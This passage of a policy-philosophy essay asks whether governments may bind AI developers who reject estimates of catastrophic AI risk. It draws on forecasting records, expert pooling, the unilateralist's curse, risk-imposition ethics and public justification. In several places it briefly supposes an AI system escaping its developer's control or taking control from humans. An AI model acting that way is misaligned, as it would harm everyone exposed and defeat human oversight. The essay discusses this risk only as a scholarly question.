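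Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement, which prioritizes AI risk, recommended the worried participants. Social ties may also have influenced participants' views, since a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Opponents also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

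In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one, which suggests that this part of the dispute has lasted.

### Track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a regulator cannot settle a dispute over the risk of extinction from AI by trusting whoever has been right more often. They first rule out the other ways of supporting a probability estimate. Insurers estimate accident rates from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small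 ones to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves only the forecaster's judgment, which the public would have to trust because of the forecaster's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how long it would take to catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always reports the true probability. The second never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates every rarer risk. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score, it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes very harshly, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

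If *ε* is the 1% floor, the two forecasters differ only on a fraction *ε* of events. On those events, the better forecaster's logarithmic score is higher by an average amount proportional to *ε*, so the average lead over all events is proportional to *ε*², or 1 in 10,000. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, so the number of forecasts needed to detect the lead grows as 1/*ε*⁴, which is 100 million. Under the Brier score, the average lead is proportional to *ε*³, so the number needed grows as 1/*ε*⁶, which is a trillion.

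But these huge numbers apply only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99% of questions where they agree, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if the organizers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, and 300 such questions pass without a single event. If 1% had been right, there would have been only a 5% chance of such a run. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling systematic overestimation of this kind "simply empirically undetectable".

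Their other objection still holds: someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures may have no special insight into AI, just as a brilliant election forecaster would not be believable if he announced that aliens were about to land. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. That is too few questions to rule out a link, but a regulator has no better evidence.

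Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say that if anyone is to be believed, it should be the superforecasters, whose estimates are lower. The forecasting questions that have been resolved give this advice only mixed support. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. But specialists were further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, superforecasters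 expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that an unprecedented event can be made up of parts that have precedents. A forecaster can ask how likely superhuman AI is, how likely it is to have the wrong goals, and how likely it would then be to destroy humanity. The precedents for these parts include machines that already beat people at chess, systems that found unwanted shortcuts, and invasive species that drove others extinct. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the whole. Tokson is right that this is better than a bare guess, but it also multiplies the errors. If each probability is too high by a factor of three, the product is too high by a factor of 27. The analogy with species is also the point on which the two groups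 of forecasters disagreed.

Tokson also points out that governments regulate climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, though he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

This argument rests on another about who has to produce the evidence. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict freedom, and for that reason they don't discuss the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Rudner's argument suggests that both are views about which mistake would be worse, so a regulator who adopts Bengio's standard should not tell the founders that the evidence has refuted them.

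### Combining the estimates

A rule-maker who cannot tell whose estimate is best could pool them. Suppose five equally well-informed specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The average is 5.2%, and the median, or middle estimate, is 1%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.63%. The table shows how these results change if either the lowest or the highest estimate is left out.

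| Method | All five | Without the 20% answer | Without the 0.01% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.63% | 0.27% | 1.8% |

A licensing scheme with a break-even probability of 2% is worth its cost if the estimates are combined using the mean, but not the median or the geometric mean. If the scheme were cheaper and broke even at 0.8%, it would also pass on the median. Whether the founders are bound can therefore depend on a choice that most legislators would leave to a statistician. These measures also differ in real surveys, such as the one Kauk revisited, where the mean was more than three times the median.

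The average is correct if the regulator thinks that one of the five is right and gives each a one-in-five chance. The reasoning is the same as in the fire insurance example. But the average depends heavily on the highest answer, which supplies four of the 5.2 percentage points. If the specialist who gave that answer wanted a rule, they could say 60% instead of 20% and push the average above 13%.

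The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. If the lowest answer were one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall from 0.63% to 0.06%, while the average would hardly change. If anyone said 0%, as Jensen Huang did about the years to 2030, the result would be zero whatever the others said. Statisticians like a similar method, *logarithmic pooling*, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and gives 0.66% here. Its advantage is that new evidence has the same effect whether the specialists take it into account before or after the regulator pools their answers. With the average, the order matters. If a test result were ten times as likely without a catastrophe as with one, averaging first and then adjusting for the test would give 0.55%, while adjusting first would give 0.61%.

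The median is hard to manipulate, and there is some evidence for using it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 questions that had resolved, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Those questions covered topics such as energy costs and AI test scores, where individual errors partly cancel. But if most people who study AI risk share a bias, the median will share it too.

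How to combine the answers also depends on what the specialists mean by them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines two experts who put their confidence in a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% mean "I don't know", their combined evidence supports a catastrophe with a strength of 32%. If they mean "I am confident that it won't happen", the experts mostly agree that there will be no catastrophe, and a standard formula puts the combined figure at 4.2%. That formula assumes that their evidence is independent. If the regulator treated the five specialists above as independent, she would arrive at a probability of about one in 75 billion and be far more confident than any of them. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who are not independent, such as those who have read the same papers.

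Lohn proposes that officials ask experts separately how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The two groups in the 2023 study began with estimates 250-fold apart, but in principle they could have agreed on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. The skeptics might have thought there was also a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group thought almost nothing was known either way. Separate answers would help researchers decide what to investigate. But Lohn concedes that these numbers, too, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and a regulator who has them still has to decide what to do.

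She could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The philosophers Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler think this is a better model, according to *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, because averaging the beliefs of peers can make them look more precise than they are. Here the set would run from 0.01% to 20%. A rule that breaks even below 0.01% is worth adopting on every estimate, and one that breaks even above 20% is worth adopting on none. Most of the disputed rules break even somewhere in between, where the set doesn't settle whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. That is a good reason to adopt such policies, but a regulator who adopted only those would in effect always be using the lowest estimate.

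### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts also differ in how much they value what a catastrophe would destroy and what people would give up under a rule. A government can make decisions that nobody wants if it pools beliefs and values separately, taking probabilities from scientists and values from the public, even though this division seems sensible.

Suppose two ministers are considering a rule that would remove the whole risk. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, but thinks the loss would be only ten times what the rule costs, because she cares a great deal about the cures that the rule would delay. To her the expected benefit is half the cost, so she opposes the rule. The second puts the chance at only 0.1% but, because he counts future generations, puts the loss at 500 times the cost. His expected benefit is also half the cost, so he opposes the rule. If the government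 averages their probabilities (2.55%) and their valuations of the loss (255 times the cost), it gets an expected benefit of about 6.5 times the cost and adopts a rule that both ministers reject.

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that any procedure for combining a group's probabilities and values must copy one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's if it meets a few conditions that sound harmless. The group's probabilities must depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. If all the members agree on a probability, the group must adopt it. And the group must never choose an option if there is another that every member prefers.

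The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin objected to the condition about unanimous preferences. The ministers agree only because their serious disagreements about facts and values happen to cancel out, which he called *spurious unanimity*. If the first minister is right about the facts and the second about the values, the rule is worth 25 times its cost. Their shared opposition is therefore weak evidence that the rule is bad.

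Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They proved in 2004 that if a group has to respect its members' unanimous preferences only where they agree about the probabilities, then, given some technical assumptions, the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. This is a good formal argument for using something like the 5.2%, but it doesn't determine the weights, and the founders and the regulator would disagree about those too.

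People can also agree on a rule for incompatible reasons. One senator might vote for a pause because she expects AI to surpass humans within a few years, and another because he thinks the technology is a bubble that wastes electricity. Their votes may be a good basis for a law, but the government cannot tell the founders that both senators accepted the risk estimate, because the second senator rejects it as firmly as the founders do.

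### When one developer can act for everyone

One argument for binding skeptics does not require a regulator to settle on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose five developers each decide alone whether to release a certain kind of AI system, and releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. All five are honest and careful, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the system. With ten developers, that chance is 65%. In general, if each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

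*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased and the group's average opinion is excellent, because the most optimistic member decides. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done so earlier but had not.

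A developer who knows about the curse should therefore not act on his own favorable judgment alone. In one version of their model, the typical error is as large as the typical effect of an action. When only one person can act, he should do so if his estimate of the benefit is above zero. When four people could each act, each should do so only if his estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They doubt that ordinary people can do such calculations, so they also propose that everyone defer to a shared procedure, such as a law or a majority vote, while keeping their own opinions ("comply in action, defy in thought"). For the five developers, a majority vote cuts the chance of a harmful release from 41% to less than 1%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake.

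The unilateralist's curse gives a skeptic good reason to accept a common decision. If four other competent developers have looked at the same system and refused to release it, he is more likely than they are to be wrong about its safety. This does not show that the system is dangerous. If the release would do good, a developer who releases it alone causes no trouble, and a vote might block it. The argument also does not establish where a regulator should set the bar, and it gives little support to a ban that applies whatever the developers think.

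The 41% figure also depends on the developers' mistakes being independent, which is doubtful for AI companies. They hire from the same universities, read the same research and run similar safety tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 10% however many of them there were. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a flaw in the tests that misleads all five, and that their other mistakes are independent, with each company's overall chance of error still 10%. The chance that at least one releases the system is then about 28%, but a majority vote would go wrong about 5% of the time, roughly six times as often as before. Shared mistakes therefore make the curse milder but voting a weaker remedy, and a regulator who relies on the same tests may also be misled. Commercial pressure raises the chance of a release, since a company that stands to profit has more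 than a 10% chance of persuading itself that an unsafe product is safe.

A veto creates the same problem in reverse. If five agencies each had to approve a beneficial model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the model would have a 41% chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat such "spoiler" cases as part of the unilateralist's curse and cite the UN Security Council veto as an example. So their argument favors one joint decision over separate approvals.

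One objection to deciding by vote is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. One answer is that the public should have had a vote too, since the war affected everyone. For AI, a vote among developers alone would leave out the people exposed to the risk. It would also leave out anyone who had stopped building such systems because they seemed too dangerous, which would tilt the result toward release. A law in one country also binds only the developers there. If other countries can build the same system, the unilateralist's curse returns at the international level, and the most optimistic government decides.

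## Imposing a risk on people who have not accepted it

The unilateralist's curse gives the founders of the AI company a reason to doubt their own judgment, but there is another argument for binding them even if they never doubt it. If their system went badly wrong, it would kill other people, who never agreed to stake their lives on the founders' opinion. Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm they have not accepted *risk imposition*. A mountaineer may rely on his own weather forecast when only his life depends on it, but not when strangers' lives do too.

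The argument has five steps:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to a risk of serious harm without a good justification.
2. Whether there is a good justification depends on the evidence about the risk, and not on the beliefs of the person who imposes it.
3. On the evidence, developing the most advanced AI exposes everyone to a risk of death.
4. At present, nobody has a good justification for imposing that risk.
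5. A government may stop people who impose risks without a good justification.

If all five are true, a government may stop the founders no matter how sincerely they reject the risk estimate. The founders will say that the evidence shows no risk worth worrying about, and much of the difficulty comes from that claim.

### A right with exceptions

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) defends a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but thinks it cannot be absolute. Anyone who drives a car slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, so an absolute right would forbid driving and most other activities. He therefore looks for conditions that justify overriding the right.

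A cost-benefit analyst would accept any risk whose total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Hansson rejects this because a factory could then poison its neighbors as long as people elsewhere gained enough. Requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it is too strict, since nobody gains from a particular stranger's driving. But people do gain from a system in which everyone may drive. Two towns can also both gain when each accepts, for the other's benefit, a factory whose products it doesn't use. Such a system could still be unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. So his final rule lets people expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

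A developer could try to meet this standard by pointing to the medicines and cheaper services that AI may bring. But a farmer in a village without electricity would die in an AI catastrophe as surely as the developer's shareholders would, and she can expect much less of the benefit. The developer can't guarantee her a fair share on its own.

Consent would also justify imposing a risk, but Hansson doubts that it is of much use in a complex society. If every exposed person had a veto, people would block one another's cars and coal fires. If hypothetical consent is enough, someone must decide how much risk people would agree to, and philosophers have never settled that.

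A small enough risk may need no justification. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed limits are a one-in-100,000 or one-in-a-million chance of death, and hardly anyone suggests more than one in 10,000. The founders put the chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000. If their figure is one in 20,000, it is five times the higher of the two common limits, and the expected number of deaths is about 400,000. So even a skeptic's own estimate can be too high for the risk to go without justification, though an estimate of one in a billion would not be. But these limits are only customs, and people accept much higher risks from driving because they get a lot in return.

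### Beliefs, evidence and facts

An act can be permissible given what a person believes, given the evidence, or given the facts, including facts that nobody knows. The philosopher Derek Parfit called these the belief-relative, evidence-relative and fact-relative senses.

A drunk driver who is sure that he drives well does nothing wrong by his own beliefs when he drives home, but he does wrong on the evidence, because drunk drivers crash far more often than sober ones. If he gets home without hitting anyone, his trip in fact did no harm. Almost nobody thinks that the police should let him go because he feels confident, or that they wrong him by stopping him if he would have arrived safely. Hansson makes a similar point about an engineer who lets one very heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but she was still wrong not to reinforce it.

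People can't base decisions on facts they don't know. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will bring partial relief. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and one will kill him, and she can't tell which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. A pause on AI could be a similar choice. In hindsight it may look like a mistake whatever happens, because the system was either safe all along or too dangerous ever to build, but that isn't an objection to pausing while nobody knows which.

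The drunk driver is an easy case, though, because police and insurers have records of many crashes and alcohol impairs the judgment the driver relies on. Nobody has comparable data about AI catastrophes, and the founders' judgment is not impaired by alcohol.

A better comparison for the founders is a surgeon who believes, against the rest of his profession, that a certain operation saves lives, and who is right. Given the facts, he should operate, but whether the evidence supports operating depends on whose evidence counts. If he has results that his colleagues haven't seen, his confidence may be well founded, but the hospital still has good reason to stop him until he shows them. Patients may die before his colleagues are convinced, which is a real drawback of going by the evidence. If a patient knows about the disagreement and still wants the operation, many people would let the surgeon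 go ahead. The Australian doctor Barry Marshall went further in 1984 and drank a culture of the bacteria that he believed caused stomach ulcers. He was right, and he took the risk himself. The founders can't take the risk alone if their system might endanger everyone, but they can show their evidence, and a government that wants to stop them should look at it.

Suppose half the experts put the chance of disaster at 3% and the other half at 0.01%. An outsider with no reason to trust either half more should put it at about 1.5%. A developer who acts on the 0.01% estimate is treating the experts he agrees with as certainly right. That may be good enough when he invests his own money, but exposing other people to the risk requires stronger justification. In Hansson's example, a man checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at his head and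 asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse.

Sincere experts can also be badly wrong about their own inventions. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Some philosophers think the same evidence can support quite different estimates. If so, the founders' 0.01% might be as reasonable as the regulator's 3%. The founders still couldn't impose a risk on strangers merely because they trust their own figure, but the regulator couldn't stop them merely because she trusts hers. She would have to add that if she is wrong, the founders would lose money, whereas if they are wrong, other people would die. That is a strong reply unless a delay would also cause deaths.

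### Stopping people before they do harm

Most people accept that a government may stop dangerous activities, but a libertarian founder might not. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best book to show him, because Nozick allows people to stop a risky activity before it harms anyone, even though he thinks a state may do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

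Nozick imagines people without a state who hire private agencies to protect them, while a few independents punish wrongdoers on their own. If an independent is likely enough to punish the wrong person, he thinks an agency may stop the independent until it finds out whether the target is guilty. The agency needs no special authority, since it only uses its clients' right to defend themselves. A government could act in the same way for the people whom AI endangers.

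The alternative is to let people take risks and pay for any damage afterward. Nozick objects that nobody can compensate the dead, that many people couldn't pay, and that people would live in fear. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month and would give you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. These problems weaken Mark Zuckerberg's case for relying on liability, at least for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity and there would be nobody to sue after an extinction.

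Nozick never works out how likely a harm must be before the risk of it violates someone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, almost any activity would exceed a limit on expected harm, though such a limit looks natural. Stealing even a penny violates someone's rights in that tradition, so the limit could be no higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is worth $1 million, that is a one-in-100-million chance of death.

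He relies instead on what he calls an *epistemic principle of border crossing*. If a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, that person may not act without first making sure, from the best position they can feasibly reach, that it does hold. Someone who consults tea leaves and then punishes a thief acts wrongly even if the thief is guilty. The founders would agree that an AI system that took control away from humans would violate everyone's rights. The principle therefore requires them to find out whether their system would do that, and a feeling that the idea is far-fetched is not enough. But once the system has passed the best feasible tests, they have met the requirement, so the principle supports mandatory testing much better than a ban.

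Extending Nozick's argument from punishment to AI is a stretch, however. Punishment certainly harms its target, whether or not it is justified, whereas releasing an AI system may harm nobody. Nobody could drive if people had to rule out every conceivable accident before acting.

Nozick also considers people who disagree about whether a procedure is reliable. He thinks they should tolerate procedures about as reliable as their own but may forbid far riskier ones. The worst case is two groups that each trust their own procedure and consider the other's very dangerous. Telling them that whoever is right should win doesn't help, because both think they are right and they may also disagree about how to settle the dispute. People who want to slow AI down and people who think a slowdown would hand the technology to worse developers are in a similar position. Nozick has no solution. He expects the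 strongest agency to act on its own view of which procedures are reliable, claiming only a right that everyone has but that nobody else has the power to use freely. A government would treat the founders the same way, and its power gives them no reason to accept its risk estimate.

Nozick does think everyone has a right to information showing that a procedure others are about to use on him is reliable and fair, and that he may resist until he gets it. A government that stopped the founders would therefore have to show them how it reached its risk estimate. He also denies that even the strongest agency may punish people merely for using a procedure it hasn't approved in advance, which counts against licensing. This may not help the founders much in practice, since he adds that only a brave person would use a procedure missing from the agency's approved list.

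The case against the founders needs only the claim that people may defend themselves against serious risks, which anyone who supports laws against drunk driving already accepts. It can therefore stand even if Nozick's larger theory fails at every step, as *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) concludes.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

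Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individuals' complaints rather than simply adding up benefits and harms, but they disagree about how to measure the complaint of someone exposed to a risk. On the *ex ante* view, which Johann Frick defends, her complaint depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a tiny chance of death gives her only a weak complaint. On the *ex post* view, her complaint depends on what happens to her, so if an activity will almost certainly kill somebody, the victim has a very strong complaint, even though nobody can yet tell who it will be.

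Two activities could each give every person in a city of a million a one-in-100,000 chance of death. In the first, the deaths are independent, so about ten people will die. The second kills either everyone or no one. Judged ex ante, by the risk each person faces, everyone has the same complaint against both. Judged ex post, by who is actually harmed, the first almost always leaves victims, while the second has a 99.999% chance of leaving none. Someone who takes the ex post view may therefore object more to a slightly polluting factory than to an AI system with a small chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that ranking, which suggests that considering only individual complaints leaves out part of what is bad about extinction, such as the loss of everybody who would have lived later.

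The ex ante view causes a different problem for the regulator. If AI has a good enough chance of curing a person's illness, her prospects may be better with the risk than without it, in which case she has no complaint about being exposed to it.

### People whom delay would harm

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give people the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, raising their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If there is a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x*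 is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In his simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years, by which time the risk is about 10%. If it starts at 5%, the best delay is zero. Other things equal, old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and some of them won't live to see a later one.

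Their claims deserve weight. About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, a little under 0.8% of humanity. On this very generous assumption, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who believes the 3% estimate might expect a reduction that large, but the founders can't, because they put the whole risk below 0.01%. To them, a pause means abandoning the sick for almost nothing. A regulator who replies that the founders care only about profits has not answered this objection.

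Bostrom's surgery comparison is flawed because a patient chooses his operation and is the one who dies if it fails, whereas the founders would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. That would still impose the risk on the minority, but it would take the decision away from the companies. His taxi comparison is as slanted as Bostrom's surgery comparison, since the possible benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer, are worth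 far more than five minutes.

Bostrom draws no policy conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, and he wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But he warns that a pause could push development toward less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban.

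A developer who calls the catastrophe speculative can't base his case on a 1,400-year life expectancy, since nobody has observed that either. Sick people have a claim to help, but not regardless of the risk to others. An ambulance may break the speed limit, but it may not drive through a crowd. If the founders are right about the evidence, however, the risk to others is very small.

### What a government owes a firm it stops

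The founders may also object that their loss is certain, while the harm the rule prevents may never happen. The same is true of anyone who pays for fire insurance. Nozick still takes the complaint seriously, because a person with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. He wonders why such a driver should bear the whole burden of other people's inability to tell which drivers are harmless.

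Under Nozick's *principle of compensation*, people who forbid an activity that only might harm them must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If a man banned from driving spends $5,000 a year on taxis and would have spent $3,000 running a car, they owe him the $2,000 difference, not the full cost of the taxis. The principle also discourages excessive bans, because people will not ban an activity if the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation they would owe.

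The founders would probably get nothing under this principle. Almost everyone drives, so a person who isn't allowed to is worse off than other people. But Nozick thinks that a factory's neighbors owe a manufacturer nothing for stopping him from using an especially dangerous process. The manufacturer loses his best option but has other profitable ones, and the same is true of programmers who aren't allowed to train one kind of model.

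This may change if the risk estimate proves wrong. When an agency makes an independent wait while it checks an unfamiliar procedure, Nozick thinks it owes him full compensation if the procedure turns out to be reliable. By analogy, if a government paused the founders' work because nobody knew whether it was safe, and then found that the work was safe, the government would owe them the whole cost of the delay. The manufacturer has a weaker claim because everyone already knew that his process was dangerous.

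The estimate would be hard to disprove. If the founders released their system and ten years passed without a disaster, that would not refute a 3% estimate, which already implied a 97% chance of no disaster. To refute it, researchers would need to understand such systems well enough to rule the danger out.

A regulator who stops a firm may have made no mistake on the evidence she had, even if the firm turns out not to have been dangerous. Drug companies get no refund for the years they spend testing a drug that proves safe, but they know in advance which trials they must run, and they can set prices to recover the cost. The founders of a stopped firm have a much better claim to compensation if the government set no standard that they could have met, or ignored evidence that they gave it. Compensation would also put the cost of the precaution on the public it protects. However, a government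 facing a bill of billions of dollars might hesitate to stop a firm that really is dangerous, and if that firm then caused a catastrophe, the firm could never pay for the damage.

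## The argument that reasonable people can reject the estimate

Even if a government fully compensated the founders, it would still have stopped them because of an estimate they reject. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument that this is illegitimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They argue that every estimate of the chance of extinction through AI is such a belief, because no forecaster can support one with past cases, a tested theory or a relevant track record. If so, these estimates cannot justify restricting AI development.

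The argument would hold even if the founders were wrong about the danger. If a forecaster happened to guess the true probability, the state would still have no right to act on the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could convince people who benefit from models that anyone can download to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

### How the argument has changed

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, but said low-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification. They restated the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They wrote that "certain kinds of restrictions" violate the principle, and contrasted licenses for developing AI models with public money for defenses against AI. According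 to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, they oppose only overly aggressive safety laws, not laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

They also called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous things that its makers never intended, a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on how events unfold, which more observation will not reveal.

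The asteroid example supports doing research, but it is a poor argument for waiting to act. Astronomers could keep measuring because the possible impact was years away. If the last chance to deflect the asteroid had come while the estimated probability of impact was still 2%, governments would have had to decide based on that estimate. AI developers may likewise build a dangerous system before anyone has worked out whether it is dangerous.

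Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written for the Knight Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He thinks its economic effects have looked normal so far, but that its abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They do not rule out precaution, and they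 consider voluntary testing of models before release one of the less extraordinary measures.

The principle has therefore changed from a prohibition into a sliding scale, which makes it more plausible but less useful to the founders. Under the 2024 wording, they could defeat a rule by showing that reasonable people reject the estimate behind it. Under the 2026 version, such disagreement only raises the standard of justification, and a regulator can meet that standard if enough is at stake. A licensing law that a legislature passed after ordinary debate would have the first two marks but not the third.

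Rules against some dangers may not meet even the second criterion. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a weapon, the terrorist would be the main wrongdoer and the developer would only have made the tool. If a system escaped its developer's control, nobody else would have misused it, and the developer would be most directly responsible. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, a rule against loss of control is therefore less extraordinary than a rule against misuse, although they consider loss of control a much more speculative danger.

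### Two versions of public justification

The principle comes from a tradition in political philosophy whose best-known member is John Rawls, who asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people who disagree deeply about religion and morality can live under common laws without some of them oppressing the others. His answer was *public justification*, the requirement that coercive laws be defensible to every reasonable person bound by them. Under this requirement, a legislature could not ban the sale of pork on the ground that God forbids eating it, because many reasonable citizens do not believe that.

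"Reasonable" is a technical term here. Reasonable citizens want to cooperate with others on fair terms, as free and equal persons, and they accept that honest and competent people will disagree, because evidence is complex and people's experiences differ. Rawls called these causes of disagreement the *burdens of judgment*. The founders could easily be reasonable in this sense.

Rawls let lawmakers rely on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". Estimates of AI risk vary too widely to meet that condition. But Rawls applied his requirement mainly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a rule about training AI models may be neither. Narayanan and Kapoor need the broader requirement, held by many of his successors, that covers all coercive laws.

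Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a justification. On the *consensus* reading, which is closest to Rawls, the reasons for a law must be ones that all reasonable citizens share. The founders share the regulator's wish to protect human life but reject her 3% estimate, so she may not appeal to that estimate. But she may appeal to the fact that well-informed experts disagree enormously and that no available evidence settles the matter. The founders accept this, and skeptics often say it themselves. She can then argue that people who do not know whether a system is dangerous should test it. The founders might reply that she is being too cautious, but not that she has relied on an estimate they reject. This route is less promising for a ban, because the same ignorance extends to the good and harm a ban would do.

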